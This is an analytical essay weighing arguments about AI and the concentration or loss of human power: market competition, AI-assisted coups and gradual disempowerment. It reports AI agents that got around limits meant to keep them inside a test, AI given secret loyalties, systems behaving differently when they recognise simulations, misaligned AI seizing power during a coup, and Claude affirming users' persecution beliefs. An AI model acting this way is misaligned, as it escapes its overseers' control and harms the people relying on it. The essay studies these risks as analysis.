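Matching an older model is getting cheaper even as training the best one gets more expensive. Davidson and colleagues report that each year the cost of developing a leading model grows 2.5 times, while the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls to a third. According to Goldstein and Salib, OpenAI spent more than $100 million to train GPT-4, and the Chinese company DeepSeek later trained a better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics object that the $5 million excludes the research that made the training cheap. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI had research costs too, and that others can now use what DeepSeek learned.

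They also estimate that the companies trailing the leaders, many of which let anyone download their models, are about six months behind. Falling costs alone don't explain so short a lag. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, matching a model that costs $1 billion today would still cost about $595 million in six months and $125 million in two years. The followers save the rest by accepting slightly worse performance, because the last small improvement requires much more computing.

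Goldstein and Salib doubt that AI will produce monopolies the way social networks can, where each new user makes the product more useful to everyone else. Developers now improve models largely by having them practise on problems whose answers a computer can check, so a company with more users doesn't necessarily get a better model. Customers also have different tastes, and some will pay for two models because one is better at coding and the other at mathematics.

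The price of using AI models has fallen quickly. OpenAI launched o3 at $10 per million input tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads, and its more capable successor, GPT-5, at $1.25. Open models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what the leading companies can charge. Goldstein and Salib argue that a company can charge a monopoly price only for tasks that no open model can yet do.

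Goldstein and Salib sketch a world in 2045 in which annual world output has grown from $110 trillion to $672 trillion. Four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, together about 6% of the economy. Competition has cut their profit margins to 1%, so each makes $100 billion, a smaller share of the world economy than Google's profit is today. Investors in AI get poor returns, most of the benefit goes to the rest of society, and wealth inequality may fall.

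They offer this as a possibility, not a forecast, and accept that a chip maker or another supplier with little competition could take the surplus instead. Competition among AI developers also limits only the first of Korinek and Stiglitz's two effects, the surplus that innovators earn. If cheap AI lets a supermarket chain replace its staff, the chain's shareholders may gain what the staff lose, even if the AI company earns almost nothing.

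The AI companies' power also depends on more than their profits. A company with a 1% margin on $10 trillion of sales would still operate the systems that did $10 trillion worth of work. It would decide what those systems refuse to do and, if Davidson and colleagues are right, could give them secret loyalties. Customers could respond by switching to a rival, but only if they knew something was wrong.

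Open models limit that power by letting people run AI that no company can switch off. But they don't make people equal, because a company with a million computers can do far more work with the same model than a person with one.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

The reassuring part of Goldstein and Salib's argument depends on six months being a short time, but Davidson thinks AI could advance a great deal in that time. He gives a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI takes over all AI research, better software alone will produce as much progress as three years at recent rates. Three years is about the time between GPT-2, which wrote paragraphs that often stopped making sense, and ChatGPT.

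If AI progress ran at nine times the usual speed for six months, a developer six months behind the leader would be missing four and a half years' worth of progress at the usual speed.

The public may be further behind than comparisons of released models suggest, because developers use new models before they sell them. Davidson and colleagues point out that Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 but didn't release it until June. If open models trail the best released models by six months, three months of private use would put their users nine months behind the leading company's own staff.

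A company with a large lead would still have to keep it long enough to use it. Followers would speed up too once their own AI could do research, and a company that is years ahead in software may have to wait for factories, permits and buyers. Goldstein and Salib's evidence can't show that fast followers will keep up once AI does most of the research, because it comes from an industry in which people still did most of it. Davidson's 40% is a subjective forecast, and it leaves a 60% chance of slower progress.

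### Who has gained so far

The companies that sell chips have done well. Goldstein and Salib note that demand for the most advanced chips keeps rising and that Nvidia's profit margins remain high. They think the markets for chips and cloud computing are much more concentrated than the market for AI models, although AMD, Intel and Google are trying to compete with Nvidia.

AI developers have large revenues but not yet profits. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that OpenAI would take in more than $13 billion in 2025, and a March 2026 news report that its sales had passed a rate of $25 billion a year. These figures don't show that revenue doubled from one year to the next, because an annual rate extrapolates from a short recent period.

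The leading developers operate at a significant loss, which Goldstein and Salib attribute mainly to heavy spending on research and growth. The developers' owners may still be very rich on paper. In February 2026, for example, a funding round valued Anthropic at $380 billion because investors expected large future profits.

Users seem to have gained a lot from AI. In 2025, the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much money they would want to give up generative AI for a month. They estimated that the tools were worth about $97 billion a year to users, many times what AI companies earned from them. People often value free services highly in such surveys, so the true figure could be lower. An office worker who finishes a report in half the time is better off, but she can't save that benefit and use it to influence a government.

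The clearest losses are among young workers. In August 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by about 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Employment among more experienced workers in the same jobs held steady or grew, so most workers still had the leverage that Hadshar expects them to lose. This evidence fits Goldstein and Salib's picture of cheap AI and a powerful chip supplier better than it fits a world in which a few people own everything, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if AI could do most jobs.

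### A ruler who cannot check his own AI

All of these gains go to people only if AI systems do what their principals want. Nobody has shown that developers can guarantee this for systems much more capable than today's. Even current systems don't always do what their principals want. OpenAI trained the agents that attacked Hugging Face and wanted them to stay inside the test, but they got around its limits.

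OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack, which shows that a developer can respond when its systems openly misbehave. Davidson and colleagues think obviously misaligned AI is less likely to be used in a coup, because few people would trust it with one. A system that behaves well until the people it works for depend on it is more dangerous.

It is especially hard to test how an AI system would respond to orders to help with a coup. Davidson and colleagues doubt that armies would train AI specifically to take part in one. Plotters would have to guess how the system would react to an order unlike anything in its training. They could run simulations, but a system that recognised them might behave differently when the real order came.

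A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argues that a successful coup would be some evidence that the AI was aligned, since it would have seized a country and then handed it to the person who asked. But the commenter also thinks an attempted coup would make it much easier for misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotter would have to trust AI with the seizure and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time.

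The history of delegates who became too powerful suggests that the danger would continue afterwards. The mayors of the palace and the Mamluks were dangerous because they commanded soldiers and were hard to replace. A dictator who had replaced his army, police and civil service with AI would have given it weapons and control over the information he received. He would also have dismissed the people who could run the country without it. As long as the AI obeyed him, he could still choose the goals and spend the money, but he might have no way to revoke its authority.

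Fear of losing power to their own AI might deter some plotters. Suppose a president values staying in office lawfully at 1, ruling as a dictator at 3, and either failing or losing power to his AI at 0. If a coup has a 90% chance of success with a loyal AI, he will attempt it when he thinks the AI is more than 37% likely to stay loyal. If failing or losing power to the AI would also cost him his life, which he values at −5, he needs to be more than 83% sure. Doubts about alignment therefore protect a country better against leaders who have a lot to lose than against those who expect to lose everything anyway.

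A ruler could make it harder for his AI to overthrow him by keeping human officers, buying AI from rival suppliers and letting outsiders inspect it. But those precautions would also leave in place people who could refuse his orders.

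## Whether people can lose power without any AI seeking it

People could lose power without any politician, company or AI system trying to take it from them, if the institutions they live under no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. It could begin as competition leads firms to hand more and more decisions to AI systems, and then spread to culture and government.

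### Six claims about institutions

The argument consists of six claims:

1. Large social systems such as the economy and the state shape people's lives, and at present they broadly give people what they want. Nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep the systems this way deliberately, for instance by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
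3. As the systems come to need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can spread to the rest.
6. If enough of them drift away from what people want, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events. Eventually they may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

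People have some influence over anyone who needs their work, even if they never try to use it. An employer who has never faced a strike still has to pay workers enough to live on, or nobody will turn up next year. A dictator's need for soldiers and officials gives people the same kind of influence. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook this influence because they have never lived without it.

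None of the six claims requires an AI system with goals of its own. Every system could follow its instructions correctly while the institution using it became less and less useful to people.

### How being needed protects people

A café sells coffee at prices ordinary people can afford because ordinary people have most of the money to spend. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and most of them earn their money by working. If AI systems did that work, people would lose those wages, and the café's suppliers would sell to whoever had money instead. People would also lose some influence over what companies do. A company with a bad reputation may have trouble recruiting today because some graduates refuse to work there, but it could use AI systems that would not refuse.

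Governments would also lose much of their financial reason to look after citizens. Suppose a government taxes income at 30% and spends 10 on a child's schooling, which raises her lifetime income by 50. The government gets back 15, so it has a financial reason to fund the schooling even if it doesn't care about children. If AI does most of the work and the same schooling raises her income by only 10, the government gets back 3. It might still fund the schooling, but it would lose money by doing so. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which get their revenue from oil or similar sources instead of taxing their citizens and can therefore give them less attention.

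But governments also look after people they don't need. Retired people do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend a large part of their budgets on pensions and health care for them. They vote, and younger workers expect to be old one day. Norway stayed a democracy after becoming a major oil exporter, though it was already one when it found the oil. People can therefore keep their political rights after they stop being economically useful, at least when they are a minority in a country where most adults still work, but nobody has seen what happens to those rights when hardly anyone works.

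The argument about culture starts from the premise that ideas, habits and beliefs spread from person to person. Harmful beliefs can spread too, but a belief that ruined everyone who held it would eventually have no one left to spread it. If AI systems wrote, recommended and read most of what circulated, such a belief could keep spreading without human believers.

Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm and became famous because people found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that culture could function without people.

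Using the government to repair another institution can reduce one problem but make people rely on it more heavily. State payments that replaced lost wages would leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. A government that restricted manipulative AI content would gain more control over what its citizens read.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People could lose their share of power while becoming richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Suppose human income rises tenfold while the whole economy grows a thousandfold. If people began with all the income, they would end with 1% of it. Most economic activity might then go into building computers for calculations that no person understands or wants.

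Absolute disempowerment means people struggle to meet basic needs. The same figures show how the first kind of disempowerment could lead to the second. AI may make manufactured goods very cheap, but it can't make much more land. Suppose people own no land, and everyone, human or AI, spends the same fraction of income on renting it. People could then rent about 1% of the world's land, or roughly 180 square metres each. Farming now uses nearly 6,000 square metres per person.

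Better technology could grow food in less space, and people who already owned land would profit from higher rents. So whether a relative loss becomes an absolute one depends heavily on what people own and whether they can keep it.

### Who would hold the power

Kulveit and colleagues leave open who would end up with the power. They accept that a few people might gain, but think a great deal of power could also pass to AI systems, some of which might in effect own themselves. They also describe states and companies that serve their own survival and growth while people remain formally in charge.

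Jan Kulveit uses His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, to illustrate formal power without real power. It descends from officials who collected customs for the king in the thirteenth century. Early kings had a large say in what these officials collected and could spend the money. The present king has almost no such power, although the authority still acts in his name.

The comparison leaves out that Parliament gained the king's power and voters later gained power over Parliament, so other people could still choose the goals and spend the money. Gradual disempowerment would leave power with institutions nobody steers only if no other people gained that power. Suppose a minister, like the executives in the Apex AI story, comes to approve whatever her AI systems recommend. People still hold power if she or her party can change the systems' instructions and make the change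 last.

### Would people with good advisers let it happen?

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, agrees that institutions serve people partly because they need human work. But he thinks power is more likely to end up with a few people, or with plainly misaligned AI systems, than to slip away from everyone.

Roger expects that AI systems will mostly not tell their owners outrageous lies, that they will not get strong property rights before people are fairly sure the systems share human values, and that no war that could destroy humanity will look worth fighting. Under those conditions, the owners of AI-run companies would still receive the profits and could see when something was going badly wrong. He asks how the shareholders would lose their money, and what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone is starving while the country builds gold statues to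 AI gods.

One of the paper's authors replied that companies do much of their harm without lying. A chief executive who notices that her company is damaging society can stop that company, but its competitors will carry on. The same author expected AI systems to gain decision-making power in practice even without legal rights, and admitted knowing little about what the companies in their own share portfolio were doing. Most investors know equally little, though they still receive their dividends.

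Tom Davidson makes a related criticism. He thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among humans. If AI systems do what their developers want, people can ask for investment advice, political advice and a warning before they lose control. Presidents and chief executives would have strong reason to listen, and Davidson finds it hard to see how they could lose power unless their AI was misaligned.

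Kulveit answers that the outcome depends on whom the AI is aligned to. If a government's AI serves the president personally, the country becomes a dictatorship, which Kulveit expects officials and citizens to resist. If it serves the state as an organisation, it acts for no particular person, and politicians will end up approving whatever it proposes. He thinks the leaders of large organisations already serve those organisations more than they direct them. For example, a chief executive who tried to shrink a profitable company because she thought its product harmful would probably soon lose her job.

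Davidson asked in return why the politicians would not see this coming and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI serving the state would not pursue the state's official purposes, which include protecting its people.

Kulveit is right that calling a system "aligned" is incomplete without naming its principal, and the operator of an operator-aligned system could well be an organisation. But directors, ministers or their lawyers have to write the organisation's instructions, and they keep power for as long as they can change them. They would therefore lose power in the way Kulveit describes only if something prevented them from changing the instructions.

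Competition is the most plausible way that people could lose power without any AI seeking it. One defender of the paper proposed a simple model with two teams, each made up of people and AI systems. The people in team A tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The people in team B give the same instruction but insist on staying in charge. Only the more powerful team survives. Team A wins, but its people may no longer be in charge of it.

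How much this matters depends on how much strength team B loses by staying in charge. If it lost 2% each week relative to team A, it would have about 35% of team A's strength after a year. A single 2% loss would make little difference. The model also assumes that the weaker team disappears, whereas the second-largest company in a market often survives for decades.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objects that people don't need to cooperate to avoid team A's fate, because ordinary selfishness should be enough. Shareholders and directors want to keep their power and will vote against arrangements that take it away. Team A's people could also tell their AI to win first and then return control. This is Christiano's idea of flexible influence, and it works only if the AI can be trusted to give the influence back.

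A selfish leader might still accept a bad bargain in which she is rich and powerful for a hundred years and her AI systems take everything afterwards. If several leaders did this, their rivals might have to make similar bargains to keep up. Aligned AI would not prevent this loss of power, because the leader would be getting what she asked for.

Good advice also helps only people who want it. Steven Byrnes suggests that an AI designed to respect people's preferences won't make unwise people wise. If a user prefers not to question his beliefs, such an AI won't challenge them. But people who do take the advice could keep their influence. If only 1% of people took it, humanity might lose most of its power, and a small group would hold what remained. That would be closer to the concentration Roger and Davidson expect than to humans losing all influence.

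### How people use AI advice now

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined how an AI assistant might weaken its users' judgement. They used AI classifiers to analyse 1.5 million conversations from consumer accounts on Claude.ai between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

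Under one definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that she has false beliefs about her situation, makes value judgements that aren't authentically her own, or acts against her values. In the example given for this definition, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrub, push her towards a view about nature that she doesn't really hold, or draft a public comment for her that misstates her position.

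The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly valued, so they mostly measured the potential for such distortions. They also looked for signs that a distortion had occurred, such as a user saying she regretted sending a message the AI had written.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
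| Severe potential to distort actions | Between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Signs of an actual distortion of beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs of an actual distortion of actions | 0.018% |

These are low rates, but 0.076% of 100 million conversations would be 76,000. In some of the worst conversations, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

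Users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trained its models on these ratings could unintentionally make the problem worse. This fits the fourth claim, that AI may become better at earning rewards for things that are bad for people. The share of rated conversations with at least moderate potential also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, but the kinds of users who submit ratings may have changed.

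The measurements are rough. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the severity of each problem on a four-level scale, and more than 95% of its ratings came within one level of a human's. It could still have confused moderate cases with severe ones, which matters because severe cases are so rare. The measurements may also undercount problems, because the first stage of screening missed about a tenth of relevant conversations and many users who regret taking Claude's advice will never return to say so.

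The study is much weaker evidence about institutions. By its definition, even a prisoner can be empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his values. A whole population could therefore avoid situational disempowerment while having no influence over its government.

The study also treats handing over technical work as mostly harmless. That is reasonable for judging whether a programmer is acting on her own values. But if every programmer at a company gave all her work to Claude, the company might stop needing programmers with hardly any change in the study's measure. As one possible link to institutions, the study suggests that teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone while expressing values that the people don't really hold. A week of consumer conversations can't show whether that is happening.

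Some of the measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose would be useful to track, such as what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems make, how much money they spend without supervision, and how hard laws are for people to understand. A rise in any of these would not prove that people had lost power, but it would show researchers where to check whether people could still reverse a decision.

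### Would owning capital protect people?

If wages disappeared, people who owned companies, land or machines could live on the income from them. Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025) that ownership would not be enough to keep them in power while technology was changing quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite his example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

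Britain's landed aristocrats became less dominant even though nobody confiscated their land. Land was the most important asset in 1750, but much of the new wealth came from factories and railways. Some aristocrats still did very well. The Duke of Bridgewater built a canal to carry his coal, and the Grosvenor family still owns valuable parts of central London. The aristocracy kept its wealth better than its political power. In 1911, the House of Lords, where most members had inherited their seats, lost its veto over most legislation.

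An investor today could try to avoid the aristocrats' mistake by buying a small share of every company. This is difficult when much of the growth happens in companies that ordinary investors can't invest in. In 2025, for example, most Americans had no legal way to invest directly in OpenAI or Anthropic.

Suppose the public owns all existing companies, worth 100 in total. The value of all companies then rises to 1,000, but 720 of the increase belongs to new private firms. The public now owns 280, so it is nearly three times as rich, but its share has fallen from 100% to 28%.

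Under present law, however, the other 72% would belong to other people. The rules that keep ordinary investors out of private companies exclude AI systems at least as strictly. Davidson also expects people to have AI systems that invest for them, much as venture capitalists do for their clients now, and thinks this would fail only if those systems were badly misaligned. The example is therefore better evidence that power would concentrate among well-connected investors than that it would pass to AI.

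Property also has to be secure. Davidson points out that owners already depend entirely on the state to enforce their rights, so he doesn't see why they would depend on it more in future. But if the state failed to enforce those rights, owners would be worse off in a world where nobody could earn a wage. A worker who loses her savings today can live on her wages. Without wages, anyone who lost their property might be left with nothing, as a pensioner who loses her pension may be now.

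People might also lose control over what they want even if they stay wealthy. Davidson thinks that if people have much more money than AI systems, they will probably keep control of culture too. Kulveit replies that culture shapes what consumers want. He notes that people who earn a little money by running anonymous political accounts can influence readers who are millions of times richer.

People would presumably own the AI systems that produced most culture, but ownership doesn't guarantee good results. Human-owned companies already publish clickbait because it's profitable. On the other hand, if AI made excellent writing cheap, groups defending human interests could perhaps be as entertaining as their opponents with only 1% of the funding.

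Millidge's example shows that the owners of old wealth can lose power to the owners of new wealth. But the entrepreneurs who overtook the aristocrats could own factories, sue their debtors and leave money to their children. AI systems can't legally do any of this. To take the entrepreneurs' place, they would need either new laws or enough practical control over human-owned companies that the owners' rights no longer mattered.

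### Would society push back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises the gradual scenario for including only feedbacks that make matters worse. He thinks real societies would also resist the change. For example, if AI destroyed jobs, workers might organise, win new laws and slow the next round of automation.

Jedlička gives the historical examples of the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machinery that threatened their livelihoods in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, people have gone on hunger strike against AI development and tried to corrupt the data that companies use for training. He expects AI to threaten many highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the technology,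 and radicals who want to stop it.

He also doubts that the change would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger worker protections than the United States, and the Chinese government has tighter control over its companies. A disaster in one region might warn the others.

Kulveit and colleagues consider measures that could slow the process, including mandatory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and limits on what AI systems may own. They think these measures would mostly help only temporarily, because companies would have reasons to evade them and countries that adopted them might fall behind. Jedlička is therefore not quite right that they leave out everything that could counteract the process. His criticism that they say too little about people organising and fighting is more convincing.

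The history of the British monarchy also supports him. Kulveit uses it as an example of a title staying the same while the power behind it shrinks, but the kings noticed. Charles I fought a civil war against Parliament and was executed in 1649, and James II lost his throne in 1688. People who hold power often see a threat to it and resist.

But resistance doesn't always succeed. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the Luddites and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the machines stayed. In 2023, American film and television writers struck for 148 days and won limits on the use of AI. They succeeded because the studios still needed their scripts, and gradual disempowerment would remove that kind of influence. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance and policing might let governments predict and suppress unrest before it became dangerous.

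People have the best chance of resisting while institutions still need them. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden social change that people bring about because they expect a technological breakthrough, possibly before the breakthrough happens. This idea makes early resistance more plausible, since a union can act before its members are redundant and a parliament can pass a law because of a forecast.

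He does not estimate how likely this is. He also concedes that a government might defeat a revolt and emerge stronger, and that the gradual scenario could continue for a long time before any revolt. His criticism makes a smooth, unopposed decline seem less likely, but it leaves open who would win if people fought back.

### Is a peaceful loss of influence bad?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, has argued that a peaceful decline in human influence could be acceptable. This is more plausible for relative than for absolute disempowerment. Britain produced about 9% of the world's output in 1870 and produces about 3% today, yet its people are much richer and live much longer. Few of them would trade their lives for a larger share of a poorer world's output. People also accept that later generations will run the world differently. If AI systems can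 have lives that are good for them, a future in which they hold most of the power could still have value.

Kulveit and colleagues would still consider the relative loss enormous, because humanity could no longer direct most of the economy's resources towards ends it had chosen. This won't persuade someone who thinks AI systems might choose equally good ends. A stronger answer is that people's influence protects their welfare as well as expressing their wishes.

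Britain kept its own government, laws and army as its share of the world economy shrank, so it could still respond if another country treated it badly. People who had lost nearly all influence to AI systems or automated institutions would have to rely on being treated well. If the chance of good treatment were 95% in each decade, independent of other decades, the chance of good treatment throughout two centuries would be only about 36%. After the first bad decade, people might have no way to recover.

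Keeping people in charge is also risky, since people have started wars and starved one another throughout history. But human rulers die, depend on other people and sometimes lose elections, so their victims have often had a chance to recover.

A decline can be peaceful without people having chosen it. In the delegation game, both firms hand over their decisions without being forced to, though both would have preferred to keep human review. A whole society could give up its influence in the same way, through thousands of decisions that each made sense at the time. Barnett's argument works better for a transfer of power that people had agreed to as a whole and could still reverse if it went badly.
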